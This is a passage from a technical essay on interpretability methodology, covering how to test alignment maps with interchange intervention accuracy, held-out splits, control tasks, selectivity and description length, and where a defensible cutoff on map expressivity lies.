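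Experimenters may also want to concentrate on swaps that are likely to fail. This biases a plain average, but weighting can correct it. The map in the earlier example gets all single swaps right and half of the joint ones, so its IIA is 0.83 if the three kinds of swap are equally common. If the experimenter instead draws joint swaps 60% of the time and each kind of single swap 20% of the time, the plain average falls to 0.7.

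To undo this, we multiply each result by a weight, which is the swap's intended probability divided by its actual one. The weights are about 0.56 for joint swaps and 1.67 for single ones, and the weighted average is 0.83 again. Asiaee keeps the weights from becoming very large by always drawing a fixed share of swaps from the intended distribution.

However, targeted sampling may not reduce the amount of testing needed. In a comparison over five random seeds, plain random sampling required the least testing at the median, both to show that a score was low and to show that it was high. Targeted sampling may still be useful for finding failures to study.

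Because a trade-off curve has many points, someone who picks the most striking one needs a stricter standard for each. The simplest correction divides $\delta$ by the number of points. For 30 combinations of class, layer and intervention size, this raises the margin at 10,000 swaps only from 0.014 to 0.019.

It is better to compare two map classes on the same swaps and compute the interval for the difference between their scores. Asiaee compared two simplified networks this way and found that their agreement with the original network differed by 0.033. The margin of error was 0.067 with the simpler method and 0.016 with the betting method, so only the betting method could show which network agreed more with the original.

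Asiaee notes that the intervals address estimation, not whether the chosen explanation captures the network's causal structure. For example, the perfect IIA of an untrained Pythia model would have a very narrow interval. The intervals also treat the map as fixed, so they leave out variation between training runs.

### Testing the unassigned coordinates

Testing more swaps will not reveal a fault that IIA cannot detect. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* examined this problem using ten simulated systems, ranging from a gas to a computer processor, whose correct high-level explanations are known. It also built six pairs of valid and invalid explanations, planting a subtle fault in each invalid one, and tested which of more than thirty metrics could distinguish the two.

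IIA detected two of the six faults, while the paper's own metric, the causal abstraction error, detected all six. Unlike IIA, it intervenes on a randomly chosen number of variables at once, can set them to values that no ordinary input produces, and can compare intermediate variables as well as outputs. It also disturbs the parts of the system that the explanation treats as irrelevant and counts any effect as an error. Without that last check, the metric missed two faults: a hidden common cause and an influence that entered through an omitted variable.

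For an alignment map, the corresponding check is to disturb the unassigned coordinates. This check makes sense only when the algorithm's variables fully determine the answer, as $L$ and $R$ do in the two-equality algorithm. If the algorithm stores only $L$, the unassigned coordinates must carry information about the right pair, so changing them should sometimes change the answer.

In the two-equality case, replacing the unassigned coordinates of one input with those of another should leave the answer unchanged. The resulting state is identical to one from a joint swap in which $L$ and $R$ come from a single source, so testing on joint swaps withheld from training includes this check as a special case. The 16-input example has 240 such states, and the lookup table would have no training data for any of them.

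The evidence for the check is narrower than the size of the benchmark suggests. Only two of the ten systems, a logic circuit and a gene network, have variables that the explanation omits, so there is nothing to disturb in the others. The rest of the evidence comes from the six constructed pairs. The researchers also built all the maps by hand. Their study shows that IIA can miss faults when the map is given, but they did not test what happens when a flexible map is trained against the metric.

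About 30 interventions were enough to distinguish valid from invalid explanations in most systems, but the number needed depends on how often an invalid explanation fails. In one test on transformers compiled to rank the tokens in a sequence, a false explanation was wrong only when the first token was the smallest. This happens on average once in every $\ell$ sequences of $\ell$ tokens, and reliable detection took about $2.5\ell$ interventions, regardless of the transformer's size. Similarly, if a map fails on one swap in a hundred, we need about 300 random swaps for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

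### A protocol for training and held-out curves

The tests fit together in a single experiment, provided that the experimenter plans the splits before training any maps.

1. Divide the names, cities or other entities into three sets that don't overlap, for training, validation and the final test. Keep some unused sentences with training names as well, so that the effect of new names can be measured separately.
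2. Train on single swaps, and leave out some pairs of values. Keep joint swaps for the test, and leave at least one coordinate unassigned. If the algorithm has only one variable, withhold pairs of values or sentence types instead.
3. For each map class, choose the training settings, the stopping point and the random seed by IIA on the validation set.
4. Freeze the maps and run the final test once, using the same swaps for every class. Report each kind of swap separately, with its no-change score and a confidence interval.
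5. Repeat all of this for the reference network, with the same splits and the same training budget.

In the third step, the validation data must be new in the same way as the test data. If the validation set contains familiar names, it will favour maps that have memorised them, and the rich classes will then score lower on the final test than they would with better-chosen maps. Choosing maps on the test set makes scores too high. If ten maps all have a true IIA of 0.9, the best of them will score about 0.96 on a test set of 50 swaps by chance.

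The experimenter can then plot the training and held-out curves on the same axes. The invented numbers below are for a task with one variable and a no-change score of 0.5.

| Network | Data | Rotations | RevNet, 1 block | RevNet, 4 blocks | RevNet, 8 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Training swaps | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | New sentences | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| | New names | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
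| Untrained | Training swaps | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| | New sentences | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| | New names | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

For the untrained network, the curves for training swaps and new sentences rise together, while the curve for new names stays flat. The larger RevNets have learned something specific to the names in the training data. For the trained network, the curve for new names falls at eight blocks while the training curve does not, so the largest map has probably begun to overfit there too. Both networks reach 0.99 on new sentences, so a plot of that test alone would miss how they differ on new names.

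If the untrained network's curve for new names had risen with the others, the split would not have solved the problem. The map would probably be computing the variable by a general rule, as seems to happen in the equality task. The experimenter would then need a different reference, such as an absurd algorithm tested on the trained network.

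## Where does a defensible cutoff lie?

No single map class is a defensible cutoff for every network and algorithm. The best-supported rule is to stop increasing expressivity just before the maps succeed on a control, a deliberately false claim about the same network. The alternatives are to fix the class in advance, stop where the curve bends, distrust scores above the network's own accuracy, or publish the whole curve without a cutoff.

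Two cases with fairly clear right answers can test these rules. In the first, Sutter and colleagues built either And-Or-And or And-Or into a network. Rotations scored clearly higher on the built-in algorithm than on its rival, but a ten-block RevNet scored almost perfectly on both. In the second, rotations fail to find the carry in two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, while a slightly more expressive linear map succeeds, apparently for spurious reasons. A good rule would lead researchers to accept the built-in algorithm, reject its rival and treat the carry as unproven.

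### Fixing the class in advance

Researchers who choose a map class after seeing the scores will tend to choose a rich one, because the best attainable IIA never falls as nested classes grow. They can prevent this by writing down beforehand how they expect the network to encode the variable, the narrowest class that could isolate such an encoding, the intervention size, and the score that will count as success. They then judge the claim by a single point on the trade-off curve. Points for richer classes may suggest what to test next, but they don't support the claim.

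This is one way to follow Sutter and colleagues' advice to decide case by case. The main difficulty is the circularity they point out, since the experiment assumes an encoding it is supposed to reveal.

Evidence about the encoding can come from outside the experiment, so the reasoning isn't fully circular. The design of the equality network shows that no linear map can exceed 0.75 in its third layer, so a researcher would know before any search that a low score from rotations there means little. If other work has found that a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, a test involving days could reasonably use rotations with two coordinates. The experiment then tests the algorithm and the encoding together, and a failure shows only that at least one of them is wrong.

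The rule works almost automatically with the built-in algorithms because training had assigned each variable its own neurons. A researcher who knew this could fix the class of alignment maps at selected neurons, require a score of 0.9, and pick the right algorithm in both networks.

A cutoff is harder to defend for the carry variable. *Parasite Features* notes that the linear representation hypothesis would permit either rotations or the larger class of invertible linear maps. Under this same hypothesis, a researcher who commits to rotations finds no alignment and claims nothing, while one who commits to invertible linear maps finds a high score and reports a carry variable.

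Preferring rotations means assuming that a swap should change the hidden state along the same direction in which it reads the variable, and networks may not work that way. Wu and colleagues argued in the dispute over illusions that a faithful direction can include variation that later layers ignore. If so, the best directions for reading and writing may differ. A hypothesis about the encoding therefore narrows the choice of a class of maps but doesn't settle it.

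### Stopping where a control succeeds

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, faced the same problem with probes. As a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the probe to predict it. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Two probes can be about equally accurate on the real task but differ widely in selectivity, and the less selective one gives weaker evidence about the representation.

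Selectivity can even be negative. For Voita and Titov's probes on the lowest layer of ELMo, it was −2.6 points.

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) applied the idea to interventions in *CausalGym*, a benchmark of how well interpretability methods can steer language models on grammatical tasks. Their control keeps the sentences and their grouping but replaces the expected words with arbitrary ones. In the gender task, for example, a swap that should normally change the model's prediction from "he" to "she" must instead change it from "dog" to "give". These words have nothing to do with the subject's gender, so any success must come from the map. DAS had some success on such controls, which suggests that part of its lead over simpler methods came from being trained on the model's outputs.

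CausalGym introduced the log-odds score that *Parasite Features* also uses. Selectivity is then a difference between two logarithms. For genuine subject–verb agreement, a rotation with the 2×2 matrix scored 4.3 in the best layer of Pythia-1b, so the odds of the intended verb rose about 74-fold. If a control on the same sentences scored 1.3, selectivity would be 3, or a factor of about 20.

On a trade-off curve, the experimenter runs the control for every map class $c$ and computes

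$$S_c = \mathrm{IIA}_c^{\text{real}} - \mathrm{IIA}_c^{\text{control}}$$

In this invented example, the real task and the control both have a no-change score of 0.5, and each class contains the one to its left.

| | Selected neurons | Rotations | Rotation, then a 2×2 matrix | RevNet, 1 block | RevNet, 8 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real algorithm | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Control | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
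| Selectivity | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

A strict experimenter might stop at the last class whose control stays within 0.05 of the no-change score, which is rotations, and report an IIA of 0.80. A tolerance of 0.10 allows the 2×2 matrix and raises the reported IIA to 0.95. Choosing the class with the highest selectivity also gives the 2×2 matrix and needs no tolerance, but this rule always picks a class, even if the highest selectivity is only 0.02.

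The type of control matters more than the tolerance. *Parasite Features* describes a variable as having an input side, which determines its value, and an output side, which determines its effect. A control can make either side false. A carry that changes the answer by 7 has the right input side but a false output side. If a noun's topic decides a sentence's sentiment, the input side is false, because the adjectives should decide it. To be confident that the claim is false, an experimenter can pair properties that have no connection in the training data, such as a subject's gender and its verb's grammatical number.

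Random answers are a different control because they test for memorisation. A small linear map might be unable to fit random answers and still pick up a parasite feature.

For the carry, a control with a false output side leads to the right conclusion. All nine absurd versions reached at least 96.6%, so even a perfect score for the real carry would give a selectivity of at most 3.4 points. A researcher would therefore stop at rotations, where the carry fails, and make no claim about it.

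When the rival algorithm serves as the control in the two networks with built-in algorithms, it scores about 0.75 in one and 0.65 in the other, even with selected neurons. Both scores are well above 0.5, so a strict tolerance would rule out every class of map. Selectivity still works because the gap between the right algorithm and the rival is large under simple maps and almost zero under the ten-block RevNet. The rival is an imperfect control because its variables overlap with those of the right algorithm. A variable unrelated to the task would be a cleaner control.

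One might object that success on a control doesn't show that the real variable is missing, since Llama could still store a genuine carry in another form.

A cutoff only has to separate scores that are evidence from scores that are not. If a class of maps succeeds on nearly every false claim, its success on another claim is weak evidence that the claim is true. All nine false carries used as controls passed. Adding one success and one failure, a common correction for small samples, puts the pass rate for false claims at 10/11, so a pass can multiply the odds in favour of a real carry by at most 1.1. This estimate is rough because all nine controls rely on the same information about the carry.

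### Stopping at the bend or at the shortest code

Many curves rise steeply and then level off. Placing the cutoff at the bend allows extra expressivity only while it greatly improves accuracy. A more precise cutoff is the point that minimizes total description length, which is the number of bits needed to describe the map plus the number needed to correct its errors.

Geiger and colleagues, in their work on computational explanation, argue that a compact algorithm is more likely to resemble what a network has learned, because people and neural networks both seem to learn in ways that favour short descriptions. This argument supports simple algorithms, but a trade-off curve varies the simplicity of the alignment map. Even a map as simple as the identity could align a network perfectly with an exact copy of itself, which would explain nothing. A fair measure of total complexity would therefore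 also include the length of the algorithm.

The rule fails on the built-in algorithms if each algorithm is judged at the bend in its own curve. In the network with And-Or-And built in, the curve for And-Or-And bends at the far left and the curve for And-Or bends somewhere among the RevNets, but both algorithms score high at those points.

Another problem with the shortest code is that the cutoff moves with the amount of data. Suppose a map without free parameters gets 75% of swaps right and a RevNet with 8,000 parameters gets all of them right. At 75% accuracy, recording which swaps failed takes about 0.81 bits per swap. Under a standard approximation, each parameter takes $\tfrac12 \log_2 n$ bits for $n$ swaps.

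| Number of swaps | Simple map, total bits | RevNet, total bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8,100 | 53,200 |
| 80,000 | 64,900 | 65,200 |
| 1,280,000 | 1,038,000 | 81,200 |

The shortest code uses the simple map with 10,000 swaps and the RevNet with 1,280,000, even though the network being studied is the same. This is because the number of bits needed to encode errors grows in proportion to the number of swaps, while the number needed to encode parameters grows only logarithmically.

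Comparing two algorithms on the same swaps avoids this problem. And-Or-And needs almost no bits to encode either the map or its errors, whatever the number of swaps, while And-Or needs many bits for one or the other. Comparing their shortest codes therefore identifies the right algorithm, even though the cutoff for And-Or keeps moving.

On the carry, the rule gives the wrong answer, even though the result looks clear. Accuracy jumps at the first step beyond rotations, which adds only a few parameters, so the bend is sharp and the code is short. A carry that changes the answer by 7 has a similarly short code, but a researcher would learn this only by running it as a control.

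### Distrusting scores above the network's own accuracy

On the face of it, a network that solves 60% of ordinary inputs should not follow the algorithm in 95% of interchange interventions. If it does, the alignment map has probably supplied part of the solution. Every point on the trade-off curve above a horizontal line at the network's task accuracy is therefore suspect.

The rule easily catches the perfect scores on untrained Pythia models, which can't do the task. It also flags some rotations, since Sutter and colleagues found checkpoints at which a rotation's IIA was higher than the model's accuracy. The rule can therefore be used to check individual scores, but it can't determine which classes of alignment maps are acceptable in general.

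A faithful map can have an IIA above the network's ordinary accuracy if the two test sets have different mixes of correct answers. Suppose a network is always right when the correct answer is True but only 60% right when it is False. On a balanced set of ordinary inputs, its accuracy is 80%. If the required answer is True for 80% of the swaps, and the network makes errors at the same rates, its IIA is 92%. Ordinary accuracy should therefore be measured on inputs with the same mix of answers as the swaps, and the comparison should allow for sampling error in both figures.

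More seriously, the rule is uninformative for a network that does its task well. The networks with a built-in algorithm are more than 99.9% accurate, so even a perfect score for the wrong algorithm barely exceeds the cutoff. Llama solves over 99% of the sums. The researchers also trained the carry maps only on sums that it solves, where its ordinary accuracy is 100% by definition and no score can be higher.

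### Publishing the curve without a cutoff

Researchers could also decline to choose a cutoff and report IIA for every map class, letting readers apply their own standards. A reader who expects linear encodings can look at the left side of the curve, and one who expects an onion representation can look further right. This also avoids treating a small difference in IIA, such as 0.89 against 0.91, as the difference between failure and success.

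Readers need a cutoff to decide from a curve whether a network implements an algorithm. Otherwise, one team could cite the right-hand end of the curve as proof that it does, and another could cite the left-hand end as proof that it doesn't.

More specific claims reduce this freedom. A paper might report that rotations isolate a variable with an interchange intervention accuracy of 0.95, that the rival algorithm reaches 0.70 with the same maps, and that the gap between the two algorithms disappears with a four-block RevNet. Each statement is tied to a map class, and readers can accept the measurements while disputing the inference drawn from them.

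For the built-in algorithms, curves for both candidates would show the gap on the left and no gap on the right. A curve for the carry alone would probably mislead most readers, because a jump among the linear classes looks like the discovery of a linear variable, but a curve for the carry of 7 would show a similar jump. Publishing everything is therefore a safeguard only if it includes suitable controls.

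### Which operations may count as evidence?

These practical rules depend on what it means for a network to implement an algorithm, which is a philosophical question. Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a class of admissible translations, which play the role of alignment maps here. Each translation turns a change to one variable of the algorithm into an operation on the network. Choosing a map class therefore means choosing which operations may count as evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

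A small circuit for the equality task with two inner nodes illustrates this. $D_1$ stores whether the left pair matches, but no other node uses it. $D_2$ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, without comparing the two equalities, and the output copies $D_2$.

A suitable map can still make it behave as if it did:

$$z_1 = D_1, \qquad z_2 = [D_1 = D_2]$$

The second coordinate is True when $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree, which happens exactly when the right pair matches. Suppose only the right pair matches in the base. Then $D_1$ and $D_2$ are both False, and $(z_1, z_2)$ is (False, True). The left pair matches in the source, so the swap changes $z_1$ to True. Inverting the map gives $D_2$ = True, because $z_1$ and $z_2$ now agree. The circuit outputs True, as the algorithm predicts.

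The inverse of the map performs the comparison. In terms of the original circuit, setting the left equality to False means fixing $D_1$ at False and giving $D_2$ a new rule, under which it is True when the right pair differs. This replaces part of the mechanism, a much larger operation than changing one stored value.

The circuit also has a short trade-off curve. If the inputs are balanced, swapping $D_1$ or $D_2$ directly gives an IIA of 0.5. If the output node outputs True when a numerical version of $D_2$ passes a threshold, no linear map can exceed 0.75, for the same reason as in the equality network's third layer. The non-linear map above reaches 1.

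On one influential account, a causal explanation identifies what to change to produce a given effect. Geiger and colleagues argue that even an unrestricted map, with its score of 1, meets this standard. It gives complete control over the output, and its operations fit together properly, so that changing one variable leaves the others unchanged. They therefore accept that the circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much.

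Their reason is that researchers have seen only a sample of a network's behaviour and usually want to predict what it will do on other inputs, rather than explain one fixed set of outputs at one moment. They may also want to predict what the network will learn from further training, and the task often has no precise boundary. An explanation is good to the extent that it helps with these predictions.

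Suppose a child solves the equality task with pictures of shapes and faces. If the child does so by comparing two judgements of sameness, the skill should carry over to pairs of arrows, provided the child can tell up from down. If it doesn't, that explanation was too general. Geiger and colleagues cite a similar result for language models, in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira.

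This argument suggests that a richer class of maps is justified in a particular case only if the variables it finds improve predictions about what the network does without intervention. High IIA on new swaps isn't enough, because it shows only that the map can still be used to control the network. The argument doesn't give a universal cutoff, and Geiger and colleagues expect that the right restriction on maps may differ markedly between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

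Further training could provide such a test for the built-in algorithms, which give the same answers on all ordinary inputs. If a network stores $L \wedge M$ and its later layers already use it, the network should need few examples to learn to output $L \wedge M$. If the RevNet's score for And-Or showed that the network also stores and uses $L \vee R$, it should need few examples to learn that output too. A researcher could retrain copies of the network on each target and compare how many examples they need.

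Geiger and colleagues list three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property: the part must contain information about the property, the system must use that information in the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. For the carry, the two coordinates in Llama meet the first condition, since they separate sums with a carry from sums without one. They appear to fail the second, because removing them hardly affects addition.

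The third condition also suggests checking Llama's wrong answers, which make up a little under 1% of the sums. If the coordinates represent the carry, answers that are off by exactly 10 should tend to occur when the coordinates indicate the wrong carry. Because errors are so rare, this check would need a large set of sums, and *Parasite Features* does not report such a test.

Judging maps by prediction makes the cutoff depend on the researcher's aims, so two people could reasonably choose different cutoffs on the same curve. Geiger and colleagues accept this because they think good explanations depend on their users' goals and background knowledge. They also suggest that a simple algorithm that fits imperfectly may explain more than a complicated one that fits exactly. If so, an IIA of 0.95 under rotations may be worth more than a perfect score that requires a large RevNet, and the cutoff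 should not simply be the first class of maps to reach an IIA of 1.

Other proposals restrict maps more directly. One would limit how sharply a map may stretch or compress distances between hidden states, which would exclude maps that behave like lookup tables. Another would allow only maps that extract what the network's later layers could extract themselves.

### Keeping the map and narrowing the claim

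When rotations reach an IIA of only 0.8, another way to raise the score, besides using a richer map, is to explain fewer inputs. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) study this trade-off, allowing a network to follow different algorithms on different inputs. For a required IIA, they look for the combination of simple algorithms that meets it on as many inputs as possible. On GPT-2 Small fine-tuned for two toy tasks, such combinations described the model more accurately than a single algorithm did.

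For example, one algorithm might reach the required IIA of 0.9 on 60% of inputs and a second on another 25%, leaving 15% unexplained. Raising the requirement to 0.98 might reduce total coverage from 85% to 50%. In this approach, the share of inputs covered measures the strength of the hypothesis, and IIA measures how faithful it is to the network.

A researcher can use a richer alignment map, which keeps the claim covering every input but makes it easier to satisfy by accident, or keep the map simple and limit the claim to fewer inputs. The narrower claim is often easier to check, because others can see which inputs it leaves out and test whether the boundary holds on new data. Each set of selected inputs needs its own no-change score, as with the groups of cities in RAVEL.

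An experimenter who measures coverage still has to choose a map class. Under rotations, the built-in algorithm can reach an IIA of 0.9 on all inputs, but the wrong algorithm's average is too low for that. With the ten-block RevNet, both would cover nearly all inputs. The spurious carry and a carry of 7 would also each cover nearly all of Llama's sums. An experimenter could plot coverage at a fixed IIA for each map class, add a second curve for the control, and apply the same selectivity test to the share of inputs covered.
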